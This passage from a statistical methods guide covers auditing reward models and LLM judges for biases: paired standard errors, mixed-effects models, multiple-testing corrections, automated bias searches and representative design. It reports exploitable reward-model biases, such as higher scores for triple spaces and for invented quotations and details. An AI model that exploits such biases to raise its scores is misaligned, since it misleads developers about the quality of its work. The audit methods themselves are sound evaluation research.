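Fractional designs also help when people must rate every version, or when each cell requires training a model, as in Sengupta's study. An auditor who wants to know how attributes of the training comparisons affect a reward model has to train a new one for each cell.

### The standard error of a paired effect

For base item $i$, let $d_i$ be the score with the attribute minus the score without it. The estimated effect is the average $\bar{d}$ over $n$ items. If $s$ is the standard deviation of the differences, then

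$$\text{standard error} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}, \qquad \text{95\% interval} \approx \bar{d} \pm 1.96\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

In the code audit, the interval for the effect of adding comments to correct programs ran from 0.011 to 0.157 over 353 problems. Half its width is 0.073, which makes the standard error about 0.037. Multiplying by the square root of 353 gives a standard deviation of about 0.70 across problems. To halve the standard error, Weon and Kang would need four times as many problems, or 1,412, but MBPP has only 974.

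To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size $\delta$ at the usual 5% level, an auditor needs about

$$n = \frac{7.8\,s^2}{\delta^2}$$

base items. With a spread of 0.70, detecting an effect of 0.1 points takes about 380 problems. The effect of correctness in terse code varied much less, with a spread of about 0.28, so about 60 problems would be enough to detect an effect of the same size. A pilot with a few dozen items gives a rough estimate of the spread before the auditor pays for the rest.

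### Why scoring the same text again adds no evidence

If Weon and Kang had scored every program ten times and entered all 3,530 differences into the formula, the interval would have shrunk to about 0.060 to 0.106. But the reward model returns the same score each time, so the extra 3,177 differences are copies. Counting copies as independent observations is called pseudoreplication.

*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, recommends analysing results at the level of the item and gives a formula from survey research for the cost of repeated measurements. If each item contributes $m$ results and two results from the same item have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of the average is larger than it would be for independent results by a factor of

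$$1 + \rho(m - 1)$$

For exact copies, $\rho$ is 1 and the factor is 10, so the 3,530 differences are equivalent to 353 independent ones. If the ten differences per problem came from ten different wordings of the comments and had a correlation of 0.5, the factor would be 5.5 and the 3,530 differences would be equivalent to about 640 independent ones.

An LLM judge's verdicts can vary between calls. At a temperature of 1, GPT-4o-mini changed 8% of its verdicts in a test by Xu and colleagues. Repeated calls reduce this noise but leave the variation between items untouched. If $r$ is the number of times the auditor measures each item's difference, then

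$$\text{standard error} = \sqrt{\frac{s_{\text{item}}^2}{n} + \frac{s_{\text{call}}^2}{nr}}$$

With 100 items, an item spread of 0.70 and a call spread of 0.50, the standard error is 0.086 with one measurement per item and 0.072 with ten. With 200 items measured once each, the standard error is 0.061.

### Base items as a sample

In 1973, the psychologist Herbert Clark described a mistake he called the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. In *Can We Count on LLMs?*, Ball, Chen and Herley (2024) retell his thought experiment. Suppose people do a task equally well with nouns and with verbs. One experimenter picks some nouns and verbs, tests many people and finds a significant advantage for nouns. Another picks different words and finds a significant advantage for verbs. Both findings may be true of the words tested, and would recur with new participants, but neither is true of nouns and verbs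 in general.

Ball and colleagues found that GPT-4 was similarly sensitive to details that seem irrelevant. They had it count how often a word appeared in random 20-word lists, with 500 lists per condition. It was right 48.2% of the time when the lists contained "mango" and "peach", but 29.6% of the time when they contained "airedale" and "aspidistra". Rewording the question about mangoes raised accuracy on the mango and peach lists to 76.2%. The usual margin of error for 500 trials is about 4 percentage points, but it accounts only for the random choice of lists.

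In an audit, the prompts correspond to the nouns and verbs, and ignoring the variation among them can be a serious error. Forster and Dickinson's *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* found that in simulated language experiments, this error made false positives at least ten times as common as they should have been in extreme cases.

*Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli* (2019) explains that this applies whenever the researcher could have chosen other prompts, even if the prompts used are not a random draw from all possible prompts. For the same reason, *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* recommends using new stimuli in a replication, and often more of them. Rerunning an audit on the same prompts and reward model mostly checks that the code works.

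### Mixed-effects models

Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2012), in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology*, proposed a general solution, the mixed-effects model, which can treat both participants and stimuli as samples. For an audit of one attribute with one reward model, a simple version is

$$R_{iv} = \beta_0 + u_i + (\beta_1 + w_i)\,x_{iv} + e_{iv}$$

Here $R_{iv}$ is the score of version $v$ of item $i$, and $x_{iv}$ is 1 if the version has the attribute and 0 otherwise. $u_i$ is how much higher or lower item $i$ scores than average, and $w_i$ is how far the attribute's effect on that item departs from the average effect $\beta_1$. The remainder $e_{iv}$ covers chance differences in wording. The $u$ and $w$ terms are random effects, meaning the analysis treats them as draws from a population and estimates their spread.

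With one pair of texts per item, this gives essentially the same standard error as the paired formula. It is useful when items have different numbers of versions, or several wordings at each level. Leaving out $w_i$ then makes the standard error too small, because the analysis counts several texts about one question as separate evidence about the average effect.

Wordings can also be treated as a sample. Weon and Kang tried five styles of comment on the same correct programs, with effects from +0.083 to −1.150. If we treat the styles as a sample of possible comments, the average effect is −0.36, with a 95% interval from about −0.94 to +0.22. The 353 problems are enough to estimate each style's effect fairly precisely, but five styles are too few to show whether comments in general raise or lower the score.

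Which terms should be random depends on what the auditor wants to generalise about. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) treats items and prompt wordings as random but the judge model as fixed, because people usually choose a judge deliberately. The result applies only to the judges tested. For a claim about LLM judges in general, each judge counts as one observation. *GYROval* gives about 50 observations as the usual minimum for standard methods of this kind, and reports that with 11 to 20 models, a test designed for a 5% false-positive rate has an actual rate of 8–12%.

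### Pools as the unit of repetition

In pairwise experiments, the same text appears in many comparisons, so individual verdicts aren't independent. Xu and colleagues therefore counted each pool of 30 answers as one observation. They tested strategies for choosing which answers to compare next by running each strategy on the same pool with several random seeds, using the same stored verdicts every time. They warn that counting ten pools with six seeds each as 60 samples would inflate significance by roughly a factor of ten.

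They averaged the seeds within each pool and used an exact permutation test. If two methods are equally good, the difference between them in any pool is as likely to be positive as negative. With $n$ pools there are $2^n$ equally likely patterns of signs, and only two of them have every pool pointing the same way. The smallest possible p-value is therefore

$$p_{\min} = \frac{2}{2^n}$$

which is 0.002 for ten pools, 0.063 for five and 0.25 for three. Among the five judges that favoured elaboration, the gain from correcting for style was statistically significant only for the two with ten pools. The other three had between three and five, so no result could have reached the 5% level, however many verdicts each pool contained.

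The choice of unit matters just as much when a study finds no errors. Xu and colleagues tested a rule that uses a few trusted labels to decide whether to apply the style correction. With ten or more labels, the rule never applied the correction wrongly in 6,000 decisions. If those decisions were independent, the upper bound on the true error rate would be about 0.06%. But they came from only 60 pools, and counting pools instead of decisions raises the bound to 6%.

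### Testing many effects

Ten factors have 10 main effects and 45 two-factor interactions. If none of them is real and the auditor tests each at the 5% level, about three will look significant by chance. If the tests are independent, the probability of at least one false positive is 94%.

The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each of the 55 effects needs a p-value below 0.0009. The Holm correction, which Xu and colleagues used, is less strict. It applies that threshold to the smallest p-value, divides 5% by 54 for the next smallest, then by 53, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that isn't below its threshold. Sengupta used a similar adjustment for 15 effects, which widened the margin of error from about 0.0027 to 0.0043 nats.

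These methods correct only for the tests the auditor counts. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) points out that cheap model calls make it easy to try many prompts, settings and ways of interpreting the output. Someone who tries 20 judge prompts and reports the one with the clearest length effect has run 20 tests, even if the report contains only one. It is safer to explore on some of the base items, write down the few effects that look important, and then test those on held-out items.

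### Showing that an effect is negligible

To support a claim of no meaningful effect, the auditor chooses in advance the smallest effect that would matter, as Baig and colleagues did in the hotel experiment. The auditor then tests whether the true effect is smaller than this threshold in both directions, by checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between the threshold's negative and positive values.

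Weon and Kang did not treat a non-significant result as proof of no effect. When they subtracted the part of the reward that a set of formatting features predicted, the effect of comments on correct code changed from +0.083 to −0.041, with an interval from −0.110 to 0.031. The interval includes zero, but it also includes negative effects larger in size than the original one, so they say only that the correction weakened the effect. If the true effect were exactly zero, an auditor would need about 1,570 problems for an 80% chance of showing that it was smaller than 0.05 points, if that was the threshold for a negligible effect.

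An effect can also be statistically significant and still too small to matter. Six of the ten pairwise estimates in Sengupta's study were larger than the margin of error, so those interactions (or their aliases) are probably real. The largest was 0.012 nats, or 0.017 with the margin added, which is still below the 0.02 that Sengupta used as the practical limit.

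## Choosing which attributes to test

Even a large, carefully analysed experiment gives no information about attributes it did not vary. RM-Bench varies length and Markdown, and the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B does well on it. Yet Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, found that this model often scores a response higher when it has three spaces between words instead of one, an attribute few auditors would think to test.

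Candidates can come from published catalogues of biases, automated searches, regressions on existing preference data, or the internal activations of the preference model.

### Catalogues of known biases

In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) built JudgeBiasBench, a benchmark covering twelve biases, most of them familiar from earlier studies. For each bias, they drew 500 pairs of responses from a dataset with human preference labels. Seven biases concern style: length, citations, attractive formatting, assertiveness, agreement with the user, emotional tone and concrete detail. For these, Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrote both responses, weakening the attribute in the better one and adding it to the worse one. For gender and race, they put a statement of identity, such as "I am a woman", before the better response. For the other three, they left the responses unchanged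 and either swapped their order, added a claim that most people prefer the worse response, or inserted a phrase that makes the second response look like a correction of the first.

They used only pairs in which the worse response was at most twice as long as the better one, except when testing length itself. This limits the influence of length but doesn't remove it, because the worse response can still be almost twice as long and the rewriting can add more text.

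Gemini 2.5 Pro then judged the rewritten and identity-marked pairs, and Zhou and colleagues dropped those where it disagreed with the human label, leaving between 291 and 397 of each 500. This filter removes pairs in which the rewriting changed which response was better. It also removes pairs that the added attribute caused Gemini to misjudge, so the benchmark may understate biases that other judges share with Gemini.

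The main measure is the bias sensitivity rate, the share of originally correct verdicts that become wrong after the change. The last column here, calculated from the two columns of reversals, gives the net change in accuracy:

| Judge | Original accuracy | Bias sensitivity rate | Correct to wrong | Wrong to correct | Net change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 83.9% | 10.2% | 384 | 291 | −2.1 points |
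| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 83.0% | 11.4% | 288 | 243 | −1.5 points |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 69.1% | 35.2% | 1,087 | 118 | −21.5 points |
| Prometheus-7B-V2.0 | 66.1% | 42.4% | 1,251 | 352 | −20.0 points |

Even a neutral rewording would change some close verdicts from correct to wrong and others from wrong to correct, but the bias sensitivity rate includes only the first kind. The imbalance between the two kinds could be due to chance for the Skywork model (p = 0.056), but clearly isn't for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

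The results for individual attributes are more useful for choosing factors. Attractive formatting reversed 22.1% of Claude's correct verdicts and 20.4% of the Skywork model's, while added citations reversed only 3.1% and 3.6%. But citations reversed 62.5% of Prometheus's correct verdicts, so an auditor can't safely drop an attribute because it had little effect on another judge. The style tests add the attribute only to the worse response, so they don't measure how much a good response would gain from it.

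### Automated search

Wang and colleagues had language models propose attributes and test them. They define a bias as an attribute that the reward model favours and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, disfavours. For an attribute $A$, they estimate

$$
\begin{aligned}
R(A) &= E[\text{reward with } A - \text{reward without } A] \\
J(A) &= P(\text{the judge prefers the version with } A)
\end{aligned}
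$$

and look for $R(A) > 0$ and $J(A) < 0.5$.

Wang and colleagues ran the search separately on 20 topics, such as Python debugging and opinions on political events. Six language models answered prompts on each topic, and the reward model scored the answers. Another language model then read several answers to the same prompt, along with their scores, and proposed attributes that might explain the differences in score. The researchers reversed the scores it saw so that it would look for features of bad answers and suggest undesirable attributes.

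The search starts with 64 candidate attributes, after duplicates are merged. GPT-5 mini adds each attribute to existing answers, and the reward model and the judge evaluate the edited answers. The search keeps the 16 candidates that best combine high $R$ with low $J$, and a language model writes four variations of each for the next round. Five rounds test 320 candidates per topic and leave at most ten.

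The idea of testing triple spaces came from a single answer with a typo. The first candidate, minor spelling errors, lowered the reward by 0.40 points, and a variation, repeated words, lowered it by 0.76. The next, extra spacing between words, raised it by 0.91. Triple spaces raised it by 0.41, although the judge preferred the triple-spaced version only 3% of the time. An auditor who had tested only typos would probably have ruled out typography as an attribute to test.

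The surviving candidates then went through validation on new prompts, with three different models doing the rewriting. This and a manual check left 17 of up to 6,400 candidates, from 7 of the 20 topics. On a final set of unseen prompts, 10 of the 17 had statistically significant effects on both the reward model and the judge. The final test was strict, so the other seven may still have real effects.

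The search can describe an attribute more narrowly than the reward model's actual preference. One candidate was a short, uncited quotation from an official or agency. For example, a user asked whether an update to the game Elden Ring had secretly enabled play between consoles and PCs. The original answer stated that this couldn't be verified, and the rewrite added an invented statement from the developer. Wang and colleagues suspected that the reward model favored invented details in general, so they tested that broader attribute. Invented details raised the reward by 2.52 points, but the judge preferred them only 15.6% of the time.

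To find out what the search misses, Wang and colleagues planted preferences for openings such as "Sure", section headers and lists. The proposal step could find the planted preference for openings even when random noise in the scores was much larger than the effect. It did worse when nearly all or nearly none of the sampled answers had the attribute. To save money, they compared each rewrite with the original, so their estimates can include the side effects of rewriting that RATE was designed to cancel.

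*BiasScope* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) instead starts from a judge's mistakes. A larger "teacher" model, Qwen2.5-72B, adds a known bias to the wrong response in each pair. The judge chooses a response and explains why. When it chooses wrongly, it has to elaborate on its explanation, from which the teacher identifies possible new biases. To test a candidate, the teacher adds it to the wrong responses in JudgeBench, a set of 620 pairs with objectively correct answers. If the judge's error rate rises at all, the candidate is added to the list of validated biases. The cycle runs up to four times.

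The method validated between 14 and 48 biases for each of seven judges, and the average error rate was 6.9 percentage points higher on the altered pairs. But because the method accepts any increase in errors, it also accepts false positives. For Qwen3-8B, a candidate called "moral licensing" passed when the error rate rose from 36.7% to 37.1%, which is two or three extra mistakes. The error rate on the unaltered pairs varied by more than that between rounds, from 36.6% to 37.1%.

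Twelve of the 14 biases validated for Qwen3-8B raised errors by at least 3.8 points, so they are more credible. But their names overlap, and the "elaboration", "explanation", "information" and "educational" biases probably all led the teacher to add explanatory text. Polishing alone could also make a wrong answer more convincing, so a rewrite with no target attribute would be a useful control.

Lai and colleagues argue that longer responses were not the main cause of the errors. On another benchmark, the alterations raised a Llama judge's error rate from 24.9% to 46.4%, and cutting the altered responses back to about their original length lowered it to 27.9%. The cuts removed 86% of the increase, so this result is weak support for their conclusion. It doesn't prove that length was responsible, because cutting a response also removes content.

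### Regression on natural preference data

Regression can identify candidate attributes without rewriting any answers. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) used 12,249 pairs of answers to scientific questions that researchers had voted on, and had four LLM judges choose between the same answers. A mixed-effects logistic regression predicted each choice from differences in the number, diversity and age of the citations, the length of the answers and how much unique content they had. Random effects adjusted for the models that wrote the answers and for the subject and type of question.

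When an answer's citations were one standard deviation more diverse than its rival's, its chance of winning the vote was 1.8 points higher with researchers and 5.2 to 7.5 points higher with the four LLM judges. When an answer had one standard deviation more citations than its rival, its chance was 3.5 points lower with researchers and 12.8 points lower with Skywork-Critic-70B, the only judge of the four trained specifically for evaluation.

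Hou and colleagues stress that these are correlations. An answer with more diverse sources may also cover the literature better, and the controls for length and unique content can only partly adjust for that. They also ran an experiment on 169 pairs from another dataset, changing publication years, shuffling the words in titles and swapping web addresses. Wrong years and shuffled titles made all four judges less likely to choose the altered answer. But the experiment left the number and diversity of citations unchanged, so it didn't test the possible causes identified in the regression.

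A regression can only identify attributes to test if someone has measured them. *JudgeProfile* addresses this by measuring 87 attributes and fitting them to the choices of 21 judges on 50,013 pairs. Each judge's weights were very similar when estimated from separate halves of the data, with a reliability of at least 0.91. This rules out chance as the main source of the weights, but a confound present in both halves would be just as reproducible. The judges also supplied the attribute ratings, and a judge that prefers a response for a reason other than clarity may still rate it as clearer.

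In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) use a sparse autoencoder to find attributes instead of starting from a fixed list. This network takes the long list of numbers that represents a text and re-expresses it as a combination of a few features from a much larger set. Ideally, each feature responds to one recognisable property of the text. In an earlier version of the work, *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, five to ten features accounted for much of the preference signal in each of six datasets. These features describe what raters favoured, so an auditor still has to test whether a given preference model responds to them.

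### Features inside the preference model

Researchers can also train a sparse autoencoder on a reward model's activations. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds one into the reward model so that researchers can trace a score to a small number of features. *SAFER* (2025) looks for safety-related features and tests them by using them to corrupt or clean the training data. This test shows that the features carry information about safety, but not how a particular edit to a response would change its score.

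Turning off a feature inside the model can show that the score depends on it, but not that its label is right. Suppose a researcher labels a feature "cites sources" because it activates on texts with web addresses. It might instead be responding to slashes or to lists of links, and researchers can distinguish these explanations only by testing edited texts.

Some work on model internals explains known biases instead of finding new ones. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) identifies a direction in a judge's activations along which scoring bias is concentrated, but it starts from familiar edits such as adding an academic citation. Wang and colleagues also looked for sparse autoencoder features that raised rewards undesirably. This worked less well than their search, but they still consider the approach viable.

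### Misses and false leads

| Source of candidates | What it can miss | Evidence about false leads | Confirmation by editing new texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catalogue | Attributes nobody has reported | Effects differ greatly between judges | Yes, but the auditor's own model and prompts may differ |
| Automated search | Attributes rare in the sampled answers, and faults the reference judge shares | 10 of 17 finalists passed Wang and colleagues' last test, while *BiasScope* accepts any increase in errors | Yes for Wang and colleagues; *BiasScope* selects and reports on the same pairs |
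| Regression | Attributes nobody measured, or that hardly vary | Unknown until someone runs an experiment | Not part of the method |
| Internal features | Properties the autoencoder doesn't separate, and any model with private weights | A feature can affect the score and have the wrong label | Sometimes, but often only inside the model or through its training data |

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often plausible explanations fail. GPT-4o compared two responses and named behaviours that might explain why a reward model scored one higher. Another language model then added each behaviour to the lower-scoring response and removed it from the higher-scoring one. Across three reward models, both scores moved in the predicted direction for only 35–38% of GPT-4o's explanations. If each score had moved up or down at random, about 25% would have passed. Smaller models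 trained on the results of such tests reached 38–48%, so auditors can expect many plausible candidates to fail.

### Why candidates look stronger in the data that produced them

Suppose a search tests 320 attributes that have no effect, each on 32 prompts, and the score differences have a standard deviation of 1 point. Each estimate has a standard error of 0.18. The largest of 320 independent estimates will typically be about 2.9 standard errors above zero, so the best candidate will seem to add about 0.5 points. Its expected effect on new prompts is zero. Selection exaggerates real effects too, because a candidate is more likely to rank first when chance has raised its estimate.

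Testing the candidates on held-out items removes this exaggeration. *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (2018) adds that the procedure for deciding whether a held-out text has the attribute must not use the outcome. An LLM that is shown a response's high score might be more likely to label the response "confident", which would create an association between confidence and the score.

If one model does all the rewriting, the search may favour attributes that happen to come with other helpful changes that model makes. Testing on new prompts doesn't solve this problem, because the same side effects will recur. Wang and colleagues therefore required each attribute to show an effect with at least two of their three rewriting models.

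Selecting difficult test items can also raise measured error rates. Lai and colleagues built a harder benchmark by generating 6,200 altered pairs and keeping only those that Qwen3-32B misjudged in both presentation orders. After manual checks, 1,178 remained. GPT-4o's error rate was 74.7% on these pairs and 36.7% on the original benchmark, but part of that increase comes from choosing pairs that another model had already misjudged.

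### From a nominated attribute to a factor

*Discovering influential text using convolutional neural networks* (2024) gives a simple example of how to turn a predictive feature into an attribute to test. If researchers use a model to find that calendar dates in a complaint predict a timely response, they can write two complaints that differ only in whether they include dates. Most other candidate attributes are harder to define.

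Take the regression result that Skywork-Critic chose answers with more citations less often. "More citations" could mean more citation markers in the text or more distinct sources, and the two often increase together. Hou and colleagues measured diversity as

$$-\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of an answer's citations that go to source $i$. If the auditor cites every source equally often, this depends only on the number of sources, so the auditor can vary the two attributes independently:

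| | 2 sources | 4 sources |
|---|---|---|
| 4 citations | Each cited twice (diversity 1) | Each cited once (diversity 2) |
| 8 citations | Each cited four times (diversity 1) | Each cited twice (diversity 2) |

The levels should be common in natural answers. In this example, suppose a quarter of those answers have four citations or fewer and a quarter have eight or more.

For each base item, the auditor writes an eight-claim answer to a new scientific question and finds four review articles from the same year that each support all eight claims. A script then inserts the citations, choosing claims and reviews at random when a version doesn't need all of them. This keeps every citation correct and the sentences identical across versions, and publication year can't affect the result. The finished texts still need the usual checks.

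The judge compares each version with the same rival answer, in both orders. If a difference of four citations is about one standard deviation in the natural data, the regression predicts that versions with eight citations will win about 13 percentage points less often than those with four. If the two win about equally often, and the confidence interval is narrow, the original correlation probably came from something else, such as a tendency to list many papers without explaining them. If the win rate falls only when there are two sources, the judge is penalising repeated citations of the same source, an interaction the regression had no term for.

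## What constructed test items miss about natural responses

In the proposed citation experiment, four review articles each support all eight claims in an answer, which is rare in natural answers. The artificial material keeps other differences out of the comparison, but a developer wants to know how the judge evaluates answers in ordinary use, and an experiment can show this only with further assumptions.

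Take the code audit, in which Weon and Kang found that comments raised a reward model's score almost as much as correctness did. Suppose a developer uses this reward model to choose among programs from a coding assistant, and concludes that it will often choose a commented program with a bug over a terse one that works. The conclusion follows only if five things are true:

1. The assistant produces both kinds of program for the same request.
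2. Comments have the same effect on every kind of program, or the audit's programs have the same mix of other attributes as the assistant's.
3. The assistant's own bugs lower the score about as much as the bugs that Weon and Kang planted.
4. The reward model responds to constructed programs as it does to natural ones.
5. The developer uses the scores for the kind of choice that the audit measured.

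Any of these can be false even if the audit itself has no flaws.

### Brunswik's case for representative design

The psychologist Egon Brunswik argued in the 1940s and 1950s that experiments should use situations that people actually meet. Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage (2004), in *The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition*, review his argument and what became of it. Brunswik objected that psychologists scrutinised how a study had sampled its participants but generalised freely from a few situations invented in the laboratory. Hammond (1998), in *Representative Design*, states the underlying rule that results generalise only to the circumstances the researcher sampled.

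Factorial designs were one of Brunswik's main targets. They make every combination of levels equally common, which removes the correlations found in nature and can create combinations that never occur there. He wrote that researchers had little basis for telling whether an experiment was typical or "more like a bearded lady at the fringes of reality".

Natural correlations matter because judges use them. In Brunswik's theory, people use visible cues, none of them fully reliable, to infer what they can't see. A court deciding on bail can't observe whether a defendant will abscond, so it relies on cues such as their ties to the community. People learn how well each cue predicts the outcome, and substitute one cue for another when the usual one is missing. An experiment that makes the cues independent of the outcome removes the reason to use them.

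Suppose an LLM judge can't check facts and always prefers the answer with sources. In natural use, 80% of answers with sources are correct, compared with 50% of those without. If the judge compares one of each and exactly one is correct, the probability that it chooses the correct one is

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.5}{0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.5} = 0.8$$

In a crossed design, half of the answers with sources and half of those without are correct, so the same judge is right only 50% of the time. The auditor would report a bias towards sources, although this preference helps the judge with natural answers.

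Brunswik's alternative, representative design, ideally samples test items at random from the environment. In a 1944 study of how people judge size, an experimenter followed a student through her daily routine over four weeks and asked her at random moments to estimate the size of whatever object she was looking at. The study sampled 180 situations this way. Brunswik proposed separating the influences on a judgment afterwards, with methods such as partial correlation. The equivalent for an LLM judge is a random sample of the comparisons it makes in use, with the attributes measured instead of varied.

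### Why an audit still needs unnatural combinations

Statistical analysis can't separate the effects of two attributes that always occur together. When the correlation is strong but imperfect, most of the information about their separate effects comes from the exceptions. Suppose a sample has 500 commented programs, of which 95% work, and 500 terse ones, of which 5% work. Only 25 programs are commented but buggy and 25 are terse but correct, whereas a crossed design of the same size would have 250 of each.

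Brunswik made a similar criticism of simple laboratory experiments. In one classic task, people estimate the size of objects that are all at the same distance, so a larger object always casts a larger image on the eye. The experiment can't show whether people respond to the size of the object or the size of its image. A natural sample has the same weakness wherever two attributes are correlated in nature.

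Correlations in natural answers can also change. Sources predict correctness only while the writers who cite them are more careful. If a developer tells a chatbot to add sources to every answer, or trains it to raise the judge's scores, sources may stop predicting correctness. The 50% from the crossed design would then be a better forecast than the 80% from natural answers.

Dhami and colleagues point out that Fisher developed factorial designs for agriculture, where researchers can create the conditions that worked best in a trial. Psychologists usually want to know how people function in environments that already exist. A developer training a chatbot is like the agricultural researcher and needs to know how the reward model scores combinations of features that are still rare. A developer using a judge to rank finished chatbots is more like the psychologist and needs to know how the judge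 evaluates the answers those chatbots give now.

Representative design also requires defining what the sample should represent. "Natural responses" could mean the output of one chatbot or of many, to this month's prompts or last year's. Brunswik conceded that his 1944 study had no precisely defined population. Hogarth (2005), in *The challenge of representative design in psychology and economics*, calls Brunswik's demands a high methodological standard, and even researchers who endorse it seldom meet it. Dhami and colleagues reviewed 42 studies in Brunswik's tradition that used invented cases. In 33 of them, the researchers combined the attributes in a factorial design without screening out unrealistic cases.

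An auditor with access to a reward model's logs can sample natural responses more easily, and can also check whether the model ever chooses between responses that differ in the tested attribute. If a coding assistant comments every program, for instance, the reward model never compares commented code with uncommented code, so its preference for comments has no effect on which program it selects.

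### How much the selection of items matters

The best evidence that selection matters comes from research on overconfidence. In a typical question, people choose which city has more inhabitants, Atlanta or Baltimore, and say how confident they are. In the classic result, people were right only about 80% of the time when they said they were 100% sure.

Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting suspected that researchers had been choosing questions in which a normally useful cue gives the wrong answer. Atlanta has one of the world's busiest airports, which usually indicates a larger city, but in the figures they used Baltimore had more people. They compared a selected set of general-knowledge questions with questions about randomly drawn pairs of German cities:

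| Questions | Correct answers | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Selected | 52.9% | 66.7% |
| Randomly drawn | 71.7% | 70.8% |

Overconfidence was 13.8 percentage points on the selected questions and close to zero on the random ones. A later review of 130 datasets found the same pattern, even after controlling for question difficulty.

Many tests of preference models also consist of items chosen because a normally useful cue fails on them. Lai and colleagues, for example, kept only pairs that another model had misjudged. The error rate on such a benchmark measures how often a model errs when the cue fails, but not how often the cue fails in practice.

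The evidence is less clear on whether selection changes how much weight people give each attribute. Dhami and colleagues found nine studies that compared representative and unrepresentative cases, and six reported differences. In one of the six, seven livestock experts rated the breeding quality of 64 pigs described on paper, with 11 attributes varied in a fractional factorial design. Between 9 and 11 attributes had significant effects on an expert's ratings, compared with fewer than three when the same experts rated eight pigs from photographs. The experts may have needed fewer cues for real pigs because the cues overlap. But eight pigs are too few to detect many separate effects, so the comparison is weak evidence that the experts judged differently.

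In another of the six studies, students rated cars. Two attributes had different weights when the cars' attributes were combined more plausibly, but the equations from the two sets of cars predicted ratings of other cars equally well. An unrealistic design can therefore get some weights wrong and still predict decisions well.

### Weighting the average by what occurs in use

Even if every combination in an audit occurs naturally, the audit may contain them in the wrong proportions. This changes the average marginal component effect (AMCE) whenever the attribute interacts with others. Suppose headings add 8 percentage points to a long answer's chance of winning and take 4 points from a short one's:

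$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{half of the answers are long:} \quad & 0.5 \times 8 + 0.5 \times (-4) = +2.0 \\
\text{one in ten is long:} \quad & 0.1 \times 8 + 0.9 \times (-4) = -2.8
\end{aligned}
$$

An auditor who used equal numbers of long and short answers would report that headings help, while a developer whose chatbot mostly writes short answers would find that they hurt.

de la Cuesta, Egami and Imai, in *Improving the External Validity of Conjoint Analysis*, found that 88% of the conjoint studies they reviewed in political science journals gave every level of an attribute the same probability. They recommend averaging over a realistic distribution instead. If $\Delta_k$ is the attribute's effect in combination $k$ of the other attributes, $p_k$ is that combination's share of the experiment and $q_k$ is its share in use, the average changes by

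$$\sum_k \Delta_k\,(q_k - p_k)$$

An attribute has the same average effect in constructed test items and natural responses if its effect doesn't depend on the other attributes, or if the other attributes have the same distribution in both. The other attributes include those of the rival response, since a judge's preference for headings may depend on whether the rival response has them too.

De la Cuesta and colleagues' main example is a survey by Ono and Burden in which 1,583 respondents chose between invented political candidates. Being a woman changed a congressional candidate's chance of being chosen by only −0.09 percentage points. But the survey gave each position on abortion the same probability, so two thirds of the invented Republicans were neutral or pro-choice, compared with only three of the 296 Republicans actually in Congress. When de la Cuesta and colleagues gave the other attributes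 the frequencies found among real legislators, the effect became −2.0 points for Republicans and +5.7 for Democrats, a difference in direction that the near-zero average had concealed. For presidential candidates, gender hardly interacted with the other attributes, and the realistic distributions made little difference.

The figures of −2.0 and +5.7 come from experiments simulated with an equation fitted to the original survey, so they depend on that equation being right. De la Cuesta and colleagues also estimated the effects from the original answers without simulation. That analysis relied on a fitted equation too, and its effects had the same signs but much wider confidence intervals.

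To apply the method to an existing audit, the auditor gives each observation a weight of $q_k / p_k$. In the headings example, short answers make up 90% of natural answers and 50% of the audit, so each gets a weight of 1.8, and each long answer gets 0.2. Unequal weights reduce precision. The effective sample size is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum w\right)^2}{\sum w^2}$$

With 200 short and 200 long answers, the effective sample size is about 244 instead of 400. The auditor could avoid this loss by testing 360 short answers and 40 long ones, but would then estimate the effect in long answers less precisely. Weighting can't help with combinations that the experiment left out.

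Calculating the ideal weights requires knowing how often each full combination of attributes occurs. An auditor may know how many answers have headings and how many cite sources, but not how many do both. De la Cuesta and colleagues show that the separate frequencies are enough if there are no interactions among three or more attributes. When only one attribute is of interest, they recommend giving its levels equal probability and drawing all the other attributes from the natural distribution.

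### When length misleads and when it indicates quality

An attribute can also relate to quality differently in each set of items. Xu and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini on LLMBar, a benchmark of 419 answer pairs with human labels. In its adversarial subsets, the worse answer is meant to look attractive, while another subset consists of natural pairs. They then fitted a logistic regression that predicted the human choice from the judge's score and the differences in length and formatting, and tested it on held-out pairs.

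| Subset | People prefer the longer answer | Judge prefers the longer answer | Agreement before correction | Agreement after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbor (adversarial) | 13% | 40% | 58% | 86% |
| Natural | 56% | 55% | 94% | 93% |

In another adversarial subset, Manual, the correction raised agreement from 63% to 80%. On the natural pairs, the judge chose the longer answer about as often as people did, and the correction had almost no effect. An auditor who saw only the adversarial pairs would overestimate how much the judge needs a length correction.

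The improvement on the Neighbor subset is weak evidence of how well the correction would work elsewhere. People preferred the longer answer in only 13% of those pairs, so a rule that always chose the shorter one would agree with them about 87% of the time. The corrected judge did no better than that, so much of its gain could come from learning how the pairs were built.

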